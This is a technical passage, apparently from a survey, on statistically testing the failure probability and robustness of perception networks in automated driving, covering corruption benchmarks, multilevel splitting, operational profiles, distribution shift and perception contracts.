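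Predictions that are off by several points could not show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. The forest is more useful for finding the combinations that need a full test. In every task, training it on the simplest combinations first gave better predictions than training it on the same number chosen at random. But the forest, like tests of pairs, misses failures that require three conditions at once. Arif and colleagues recommend adding some three-way tests if engineers suspect such an effect.

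Composed perturbations can also make an image unrecognisable, and then the network's error isn't informative. Arif and colleagues tried to filter out such images with an automatic measure of realism, but in one example it gave the same score to a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one. They conclude that someone who knows the application has to set the limit.

### Passing a familiar suite

Once a suite is public, developers can train their models on it or on something similar. A common precaution is to test a model on a corruption absent from its training, but this works only if the training contained nothing very similar.

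Yin and colleagues showed how much the similarity matters. For each of 13 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, they trained networks on the other corruptions and tested them on the one left out. The table compares some of the results with those from ordinary training.

| Corruption left out of training | Ordinary training | Training on the others | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% | +35.9 |
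| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 85.0% | +28.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 93.4% | +25.7 |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% | +7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% | +0.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% | −0.9 |

The networks tested on shot noise had trained on two other kinds of noise, and those tested on frosted-glass blur had trained on other blurs. No other corruption in the suite closely resembles fog, and training on all the others hardly helped. Part of the difference is that the ordinary network was already good in fog and had less room to improve. But AutoAugment reached 94.6% in fog, so some improvement was possible.

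A developer who left only shot noise out of training could truthfully report a gain of 26 points on an "unseen" corruption, but that wouldn't imply a similar gain on a corruption unlike any in the training data. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one set of corruptions often failed to improve performance on others, and they warn developers against fitting their methods to held-out corruptions.

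Even corruptions from the same broad group can give very different results. Cheng and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network with their toolbox, which measures how much each perturbation lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. Haze and fog had almost no effect, but the network needed improvement against snow and a gradient attack. Gaussian noise reduced its confidence in one end-of-no-overtaking sign from 100% to 16.6%. If fog had been the suite's only weather condition, the network would have seemed robust to bad weather.

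A long list of corruptions may be less varied than it looks. Hsiang and Chen criticise a standard suite of 15 corruptions for ignoring the overlap among them, and propose removing those that closely resemble others. This saves time and stops three similar kinds of noise from dominating the average. However, how much of the suite remains depends on how much overlap is allowed, and the shorter list still leaves out any corruption missing from the original.

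The artificial distortions in LAION-C are meant to be unfamiliar to today's models, but they are now public, and a future model may train on them or on images that happen to resemble them. Yin and colleagues expected in 2019 that benchmarks would have to change as models improved. They noted that AutoAugment, the best method in their comparison, made networks less robust at some frequencies. Networks trained with it were also 2.5 points less accurate on pixelated images than networks trained the ordinary way.

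An assessor could avoid this problem by choosing some of the corruptions after the developer has finished training and keeping them secret until the test. The results would be more informative about unfamiliar conditions than a score on a public suite. They would still depend on which corruptions the assessor thought to include, and the next assessment would need new ones once the developer had seen these and retrained the model.

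### Sampling structured parameters

Defenders of random testing can reply that their method doesn't require changing each pixel independently. A tester can randomly choose a fog density, a camera angle or the position of a smudge, then change the whole image to match. Engstrom and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found a severe weakness with only one random rotation per image.

Sampling structured perturbations directly is a good answer to the k/n problem. If every draw is a rotation, none of its energy goes into unrelated directions. The zero-failure bound still applies, under the chosen distribution of fog, angles or smudges. For weather and sensor noise, such a test gives much better evidence than a pixel-noise test with the same number of draws.

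The tester still has to know which parameters to include. A suite that varies rotation and shift doesn't test for raindrops, however many angles it samples. Deriving perturbations from the operating conditions, as in the third view, can help, although this can miss a condition too.

The test must also reproduce the correlations between parameters. Suppose thick fog is present 2% of the time and the sun is low 10% of the time. A tester who draws them independently produces both together in 0.2% of scenes. If half of all thick fog occurs around sunrise, when the sun is low, the two actually coincide 1% of the time. A detector that fails only when they coincide would then fail five times as often on the road as in the test. A tester who checked fog and sun separately against weather records would not notice the error, because each has the correct frequency.

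Drawing a new perturbation for every image also misrepresents lasting conditions, such as a camera knocked out of alignment. A tester could instead draw one camera angle for each simulated vehicle, keep it for the whole journey, and report how many vehicles fail repeatedly.

### Random draws and directed search

Once testers have chosen the parameters, they can search for harmful values instead of sampling at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared several search methods. One tried ten random transformations of each image and kept the worst. Another followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps, as a gradient attack does, but adjusted the angle and shifts instead of the pixels. The most thorough tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the remaining accuracy for networks with ordinary training and for networks also trained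 on random rotations and shifts.

| Test | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, rotations in training | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, rotations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 92.6% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| Worst of ten random ones | 20.1% | 79.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 85.9% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
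| Full grid | 2.8% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

For ordinary networks, 200 steps of gradient search did no better than a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images and found many small peaks and, on handwritten digits, large flat areas, where a search that only moves uphill soon gets stuck. Gradient attacks on pixels work much better because they can adjust thousands of values at once. A failed gradient search over physical parameters is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and ten random draws may be a better test.

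Random draws missed many errors that the grid found. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 20.1% of images correctly under all ten draws, but only 2.8% across the full grid. If every image had failed at the average rate of 39%, fewer than 1% would have survived ten draws, so some images must have been far more vulnerable than others. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by counting the grid points that caused errors. Most images had only a few, while a substantial minority failed at 20% or more of the grid points.

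Ten random draws will find an error about 89% of the time if 20% of the transformations are harmful, but only 10% of the time if 1% are. If just one of the 775 grid points is harmful, it takes about 2,300 random draws from the grid to have a 95% chance of hitting it. Trying every grid point once takes only 775 tests and is certain to find it.

The ImageNet results show how a random test can overstate an improvement. Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under one random transformation from 63.4% to 68.6%, above the network's accuracy on unchanged images. Under the full grid, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. A developer who used only the random test would conclude that the training had solved most of the problem. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network on the worst of ten random transformations. Its accuracy under the grid rose to 52.8%, and it did as well on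 unchanged images as the ordinarily trained network.

A grid can miss errors between its points. The harmful angles for a single image were often scattered among safe ones, and the grid tried only every second degree. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in similar experiments. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly more than the coarser one, so the coarse grid had found most of the vulnerable images. Proving that no harmful angle exists would require a certificate.

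A uniform grid over a few parameters also gives two results from one test. The share of harmful points estimates the failure probability when all values are equally likely, and a tester can weight points by how common they are in use. The same data show whether an image has any harmful point, which matters for conditions that persist. Supporters of a measured failure probability and supporters of worst-case evaluation could therefore use the same test, at least for a camera with three parameters.

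Grid testing becomes impractical with many parameters because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten parameters with five values each give almost 10 million combinations per image. Random sampling avoids this growth because the number of draws needed to find a failure depends only on the share of combinations that are harmful. But that share often shrinks as parameters are added. If failure requires each of three parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range, one draw in 1,000 is harmful. With six such parameters, it is one in a million.

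Vassilev and colleagues faced this problem after testing every combination of their conditions, which left them unable to add more conditions or use finer steps. They suggest either random sampling or a search that concentrates on scenes similar to those where the detectors already performed badly. A tester could do both, first drawing scenes at random to estimate the failure probability and then searching around the worst ones. The estimate must exclude scenes from the search, because the tester chose them for being difficult and they would make failures look more common than they are.

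## How small a failure probability random testing can establish

The braking example allowed one miss in 1,000 in thick fog. Some safety targets are a million times stricter, so the zero-failure bound requires a million times as many error-free draws for the same 95% confidence. The table compares how long a computer needs for the draws, at 10,000 images a second, with how long 100 test cars would need to collect as many real encounters if each car met 50 pedestrians a day.

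| Failure probability | Error-free draws | Computer | 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 seconds | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 seconds | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 minutes | 1.6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.5 days | 1,600 years |

Testing three billion noisy copies of one photograph would therefore take three and a half days of computing, but supporting a claim about failure probability on the road would require three billion different encounters.

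Noisy copies can't stand in for encounters because copies of the same photograph tend to fail together, and the strength of that tendency determines how much they are worth. Suppose a tester makes m copies of each of k photographs, and the errors on two copies of the same photograph have a correlation of c. For estimating the average error rate, the km results are worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)c]

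independent ones. With 3,000 photographs, 1,000 copies of each and a correlation of 0.5, three million results are worth about 6,000. More copies would hardly help, since the value can never exceed k/c, which is also 6,000 here.

Successive video frames have the same problem. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. If errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation fades steadily with the time between frames, the hour provides about as much evidence as 540 independent frames. Even that figure is too high, because the hour probably covers only one kind of weather and a few roads. Independence is not strictly necessary for a statistical argument, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues for software in general. But an assessor who drops the assumption has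 to model the dependence, and strongly dependent results still carry less information than independent ones.

### Multilevel splitting

Three and a half days per image is too slow for a test set of thousands. Webb and colleagues reduce the work with multilevel splitting, which treats one very rare event as a sequence of fairly common ones. The technique dates back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission.

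The method needs a score that shows how close the model is to an error. Webb and colleagues use the model's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. This number is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when it errs. With uniform noise, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed copies of the image and compute the score of each.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the scores reach. A random perturbation reaches it with a probability of about 0.1.
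3. Discard the copies below that level and duplicate the survivors until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level or takes the perturbation outside the permitted range.
5. Find the level that the top tenth of the new scores reach, and repeat from step 3 until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the fractions from all the levels.

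If the algorithm passes five levels with a fraction of 0.1 each, and 40% of the copies at the last level are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. Without the moves in step 4, the later levels would contain only duplicates of a few early draws.

Each level multiplies the probability by a tenth and takes the same number of network runs, so reaching one in a billion takes nine levels. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, which Webb and colleagues used in one experiment, that means about 90 million runs. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate the same probability with a standard error of 10%.

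In that experiment, a small network with six inputs predicted whether two cars would collide. An exact verifier could check its 500 properties, 172 of which had violations. Webb and colleagues' splitting method found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds. Webb and colleagues then tried splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters. Each estimate took five to 15 minutes, and the results agreed with plain sampling when errors were common enough to compare the two.

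If the model has no errors within the permitted range, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and report a failure probability of zero.

Any error the algorithm finds is real, but the probability estimate has a weaker guarantee. It is correct on average if step 4 samples perfectly from the perturbations above each level. A limited number of small steps can only approximate this. Webb and colleagues found that larger M gave better results, especially for rare errors and for images with more pixels. They could check the estimate's accuracy on the collision network only for probabilities above about three in 10 million, because plain sampling was too imprecise below that.

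The algorithm could miss an isolated region of errors at later levels. Suppose the scores rise gradually towards one region of errors with a probability of 10⁻¹², while another region, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, is a spike surrounded by ordinary scores. After five levels, only 10⁻⁵ of the original perturbations remain, and the spike makes up one in 1,000 of them, so perfect sampling would find it. But the algorithm has already discarded the ordinary perturbations around the spike, so small steps have no permitted path into it. The estimate would be 10⁻¹², which is 10,000 times too low, and repeated runs would probably agree with one another.

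### Testing against a threshold

A safety argument may depend only on whether the failure probability is below some critical value. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a pass-or-fail test for this. The algorithm can work with only two perturbed copies. At each step it discards the copy with the lower score, duplicates the other, and moves the duplicate by random steps that keep its score above the discarded one's.

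With N copies and perfect sampling, the algorithm takes on average about N × ln(1/p) steps to reach an error that has probability p. For two copies and p = 10⁻³⁰, this is 138 steps. The actual number varies by chance, so Tit and colleagues set the limit at 167 steps. A model passes if the algorithm takes 167 steps without reaching an error. A model with a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰ or more should pass at most 1% of the time. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is 64 steps. Testing for 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore takes 2.6 times as many steps, whereas plain sampling would need 10²⁰ times as many draws. Each step took 20 to 40 runs of the network in their experiments.

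They applied the test to 100 ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly, with a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵ and uniform noise in every pixel value:

| Network | Largest change per value | Images that passed | Average runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 |

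The slowest of these tests averaged 34 seconds per image. Establishing a failure probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵ with the zero-failure bound would take about 9,500 years at 10,000 images a second.

Part of the saving comes from running a pass-or-fail test, which is easier than estimating the probability precisely. With perfect sampling, Webb and colleagues' 10,000 copies would give an estimate of a 10⁻¹⁵ probability accurate to within about 12%, but two copies would give one accurate only to within a factor of about 60. That imprecision is acceptable for the test because the 1% limit already allows for it.

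The 1% limit is less secure. Tit and colleagues prove that it holds as the number of moves per step grows without limit, but they used 20 or 40. They also compared their test with an exact verifier on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. The verifier settled 219 of 225 cases and found the required property false in 112. The sampling test, with a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, wrongly passed nine of those 112, and ten repetitions gave the same decisions. Tit and colleagues think that the violations in those nine cases were rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰, so the test was right about the probability although the property was false. That is possible, but the result would have been the same if the violations lay in an isolated region that the moves never reached.

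Sampling and verification together can bound the share of images without errors. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, a fast verifier proved that 22% of the images had no errors, and the sampling test found errors in changed versions of 15% of the images. The share without errors is therefore between 22% and 85%. Neither method could narrow this range, though a slower verifier might.

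### From single images to the whole range of use

Even a perfect estimate around every test image leaves open how often the system will meet images like these. Dong, Huang and colleagues address this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the failure probability in cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, and λ is the overall probability of misclassifying the next input. The values of Opᵢ make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system.

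Dong and colleagues' worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart in the data, so they use square cells with sides of 0.004 and assume each cell has only one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the density of the collected points, then sample random points in each cell to see how often the model errs.

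The failure probability averaged 0.30% over all cells. Weighting each cell by how often it occurs in use raised this to 0.49%, because the model made most of its errors near the decision boundary, where many of the points lay. Dong and colleagues give a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. That limit follows from their formula only if the figure they list as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

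A more serious problem is that the model misclassified 1.8% of the points in the ordinary test set. If those points represent the operational profile, as the method assumes, 1.8% is also an estimate of λ, and it is nearly four times as high. One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues use the model's own majority answer as the correct label in cells that contain no collected points, so a cell where the model is always wrong counts as one where it is always right. They acknowledge that detecting such regions would require human labelling or some other method.

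The space of possible images has too many cells for this approach. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the density of those numbers, and test a random sample of regions with Webb and colleagues' method. The overall estimate is a weighted average over the sampled regions. It covers only the differences between images that the compressed version preserves, and it does not account for uncertainty in the density estimate.

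Dong and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. The compression reduced images with 196,608 values to eight numbers each. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability. In a second case study, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, and adversarial training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The estimates for the robot showed that adversarial training could make the detector less reliable overall, a risk that a test of robustness alone would have missed. They suggest basing the underwater vehicle's safety target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that data on this are scarce.

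*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) proposes a simpler global measure, with a separate score for each class. The method takes 100 images of a class, estimates the robustness around each correctly classified one, and averages the results. The score is the probability that a perturbation changes the model's confidence by less than a chosen amount, so it isn't quite one minus a failure probability. With that amount set to 0.07, scores on a CIFAR-10 network ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images showed only the Airbus A320-200, a type also in the training data.

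Levy and colleagues allow an error of five percentage points in each score. The classes differ by less than half a point, so this tolerance is too wide to confirm their ranking. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded values is far from its true value, they calculate that the chance of a larger error is below 0.16% for every class. They set the bounds at five standard deviations either side of the observed scores. With the only guaranteed bounds, 0 and 1, the inequality would have allowed a chance of up to 61% that a score was more than five points too high. The narrower bounds are valid only if no image in the class scores drastically worse than those in the sample. If one ship image in 100 had a score of zero, a sample of 100 ship images would include none of them 37% of the time.

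The scores for single images rely on extrapolation too. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. The method samples the model's confidence in wrong labels, fits a normal distribution, and calculates how much of it lies above the point where the answer changes. Suppose the mean confidence is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the answer changes at 0.50. That point is eight standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ even if no sample came close to an error. The method checks statistically that the normal distribution fits, but a sample can't show whether the fit still holds eight standard deviations out.

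### Errors in the test distribution

A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under uniform noise is of little use if real cameras also produce other kinds of noise. If a sensor loses several rows of pixels once in a million images and the model always fails on those images, the model's failure probability in use is at least one in a million, regardless of the result of the noise test.

If the distribution is wrong by a limited amount, a simple bound applies. Suppose every input on which the model fails is at most r times as likely in use as in the test. Each of these inputs then contributes at most r times as much to the failure probability, so

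P(failure in use) ≤ r × P(failure in the test).

For example, suppose a detector fails on one test scene in 10,000, and only in thick fog. If thick fog is five times as common on the road as in the test, the detector fails on at most one road scene in 2,000. This assumes that the test and the road have the same mix of fog, since denser fog on the road could raise r well above five.

If the test omits a condition, r has no limit, because the condition's probability in the test was zero. Its frequency in use still limits how often it can cause failures, so a condition that occurs on one trip in 1,000 can cause failures on at most one trip in 1,000. But the tester needs evidence of that frequency, and the zero-failure bound applies here too. To show that unlisted conditions make up less than a millionth of scenes, the tester needs to observe about three million independent road scenes and find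 no such condition in any of them. Testing more noisy copies of existing images can't replace these observations.

A small error in the distribution can also make r very large. Suppose a tester uses the same Gaussian noise as before, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 3,072 values, but the camera in use also brightens every value by 0.02, which is about five steps out of 255 and which few people would notice. This moves the centre of the distribution by 0.02 × √3,072 = 1.11, or 11.1 standard deviations of the noise in that direction. The tested and actual distributions then overlap by only about three parts in 100 million. A typical perturbation in use is about 5 × 10²⁶ times as likely as it was in the test, so the bound is useless.

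None of this means that the model will fail, because it might ignore overall brightness. In the worst case, however, a flat decision boundary lies at right angles to the direction of the offset, and a failure probability of p in the test becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 11.1)

in use. To guarantee at most one failure in 10,000 with the offset, the tester would have to show a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹ without it. Tit and colleagues' smallest critical value is in that range, but a safety case would then depend on their sampler finding every relevant error region at that level.

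Including the offset in the test is much easier. If the tester draws it uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and adds the usual noise, and the offset in use is distributed uniformly between 0.01 and 0.03, r is only five. A test with 150,000 error-free draws, each from a different scene, would then establish a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 in use. The tester must know that the offset exists but doesn't need to know its exact value.

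### The limits of statistical demonstration

In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered targets such as a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

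The target is even smaller per input. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its probability of failure on each input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is close to the critical value in Tit and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but their value applies to noise around one photograph, while the flight target applies to whatever inputs the system receives in flight.

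Even if developers fix errors as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this extrapolation to data from six programs whose failure rates fell by a roughly constant factor with each correction. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

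Faster testing works for some systems. If a system has to act only once a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 1.3 years. But a camera system has to act many times a second. Replaying images at 10,000 a second instead of ten would reduce 1.1 million years to about 1,100, and the tester would still need the same number of independent images.

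*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concludes that such high dependability can't be confirmed in advance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

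A test record without errors proves little about future performance. An assessor who starts out considering every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then sees n scenes without an error, should give the next n scenes only about a 50% chance of also being error-free.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of scenes needed. Suppose design reviews and experience with similar models leave an assessor 90% sure that a model practically never fails, with a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000 scenes. The assessor then needs about 7,500 error-free scenes to be 95% sure, instead of the usual 30,000. But the reduction is the same factor of four at every target, so one in a billion would still take about 750 million scenes. A stronger prior would reduce that further, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on the prior. It is also hard to justify 90% confidence that a perception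 model practically never makes errors.

Many useful targets for failure probability are less extreme. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that knowing a failure probability to within a factor of ten is enough to make meaningful decisions about a system, and that developers can often run millions of automated tests. It estimates that a 32-core computer could test every input to a small program in 24 hours if the inputs were three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Those inputs have 2²⁷ (about 134 million) combinations. A small colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so exhaustive testing is infeasible for perception, but the argument about moderate targets still applies.

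Redundancy could make moderate targets sufficient. If a car has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 30,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 900 million encounters. Each detector would need only about 90,000 error-free encounters to establish its own miss rate. Butler and Finelli doubt the independence assumption because experiments can't confirm it at such low failure rates. If something, perhaps fog, hides one pedestrian in a million from both detectors, they jointly miss at least one in a million. Showing directly that joint misses are rarer than one in a billion would again take three billion encounters, with both detectors running.

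## Whether a model's test result carries over to the whole system

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in one video frame will usually still brake. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, it travels less than half a metre before the next frame. Many systems also have a tracker, software that predicts where each object should be and keeps track of it for a few frames if the detector loses it. An error on one image is therefore not enough to create a hazard.

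A good test result is neither sufficient nor necessary for a car to stay in its lane. Suppose a lane-keeping model misjudges the direction of the road by 1° on every image, which a test might count as correct. At 50 km/h the car then drifts sideways by 0.24 metres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 3.5 seconds if nothing corrects the error. An error of 10° in a single frame would look far worse in a test, but at 30 frames per second it would move the car sideways by only 8 centimetres, even if the car could turn instantly.

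### Misses that last

The danger depends on how long misses last. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it fails in a given run of ten consecutive frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. That probability approaches 1% when one lasting condition causes all the misses.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that a miss is followed by another. Every row assumes that the detector misses 1% of frames, and the last column assumes an hour of video with a pedestrian always in view.

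| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Ten given frames all missed | Runs of ten or more misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 | 42 |
| 99% | 1 in 109 | 10 |

The bottom row has fewer runs of misses than the row above it because each run lasts longer, over three seconds on average. To tell the four detectors apart, a tester has to test them on video and record how long their misses last.

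In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give a safety guarantee for mobile robots that allows for hazards the robot keeps missing. Their robot uses a vision-language model to recognise hazards such as a wet floor, and its controller keeps it out of the dangerous area if it detects the area before entering. Because an area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, they reserve part of the permitted risk for contexts in which the model can't detect the hazard at all, and assume a deliberately low detection probability in the others. A developer who permits a total risk of 5% might reserve 2% for the contexts where detection is impossible and leave 3% for chance misses in the rest. Evidence for the 2% would have to come from many different places, because repeated looks at one wet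 floor show only whether the model can detect that floor.

### Offline scores and simulated driving

An offline test runs a model on a fixed set of images. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a real or simulated car, so each output affects the next image. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the model may have seen few such views in training. Its errors can then grow, although a good controller may correct them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Haq and colleagues in which offline tests were too optimistic because they did not reveal several safety violations that appeared in simulation.

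In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used both kinds of test. They collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier research and kept 32, leaving out those that made the image invalid, for instance by turning the road upside down. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five levels of strength, so the levels reflect what people can recognise rather than what a car is likely to meet.

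The offline test used SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over the classes. The closed-loop test used DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. One version was trained in the Udacity simulator and another in a simulator of Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. Each version drove ten roads at five strengths of each perturbation, or 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

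| Perturbation | Offline score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

The offline scores were almost no use for predicting which perturbations would disrupt the driving. Impulse noise lowered the offline score as much as any perturbation but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely changed the offline score, yet it made the car in Udacity leave its lane on 35 of 50 drives. Across the 31 perturbations with all three scores (counting more and less saturation separately), the correlation between the offline score and the share of completed drives is about 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car.

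The two tests used different models, tasks and images, so the results don't establish that a model's offline score fails to predict its own driving. A fair comparison would test DAVE-2's steering commands offline and then let the same network drive. The results do show that a developer can't choose perturbations for one component by looking at what harms another. Even the two versions of DAVE-2 had a correlation of only 0.30. Lambertenghi and colleagues think differences in how the simulated cars move probably explain why Udacity had more failures.

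The share of completed drives is also an imperfect measure of safety. Compression artefacts caused 17 failures in Udacity, but in 16 of them the car's only fault was driving too slowly. Under Gaussian noise, the Udacity car completed 86% of its drives, but on those drives its average jitter, a measure of unsteadiness within the lane, rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

Further training on perturbed images helped in simulated weather. On a new set of test roads in Udacity, the number of times DAVE-2 left the road fell from 12 to 6 in fog, 8 to 3 in rain and 9 to 3 in snow. It also fell from 5 to 3 in normal weather, so part of the gain may have come from the additional roads in the training data. The largest reported improvement was from 5% to 85% of drives completed under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint, since seven failures would have left the original network with about 50%.

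### How much error a controller can tolerate

A perception contract specifies which errors a controller can safely handle. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and R a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, known as an invariant. The perception model's estimate in environment e is h(x, e). The controller g turns an estimate into a command, and f gives the vehicle's next state. The contract assigns a set of permitted estimates, M(x), to each state and has to meet two conditions:

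- conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e that the contract covers;
- correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

For example, suppose a car has to stay within 0.8 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller moves the car towards the centre by half the estimated offset. If the true offset is d and the estimate is d + b, the new offset is

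d − (d + b)/2 = (d − b)/2.

When d and b are both between −0.8 and 0.8, so is the new offset. The contract can therefore permit any estimate within 0.8 metres of the truth. An error of 1 metre violates the contract, but a single one moves a centred car only 0.5 metres, and a correct estimate at the next step brings the car back to 0.25 metres from the centre. If the error persists, the car is 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 metres from the centre, so it becomes unsafe at the third step.

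A contract also gives random testing a more useful definition of failure. A tester can count only the estimates outside M(x), rather than every inaccurate one, and apply the zero-failure bound to that count. An attacker's search or a verifier can use the same definition. Earlier researchers used contracts to prove that a camera-based lane-keeping system stays in its lane, but they could only check on data whether perception met the contract. The proof therefore assumes that perception stays within the contract's limits, and the evidence for that assumption still comes from tests.

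A car can't look up M(x) while driving because it doesn't know its true state, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. Given an estimate, their method finds the set of true states that could have produced it and gives the controller the most dangerous one. If the estimated gap to the car in front is 30 metres, but past data show that the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22. They prove that the vehicle stays safe if the set always contains the true state, if the controller is safe with perfect perception, and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

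Miao and colleagues tested this in CARLA, with one network detecting vehicles and another detecting lanes. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With the networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe and the other 45 ended in a collision or lane departure. They chose the five bad kinds of weather for their severity, so 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of a failure rate. Their correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8% on average.

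The 12 remaining failures occurred because the calculated set did not always contain the true state. Miao and colleagues had trained a network on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to predict these sets. On data not used for training, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That average doesn't show how long the true state stays outside the set each time, and the lane example shows why duration matters.

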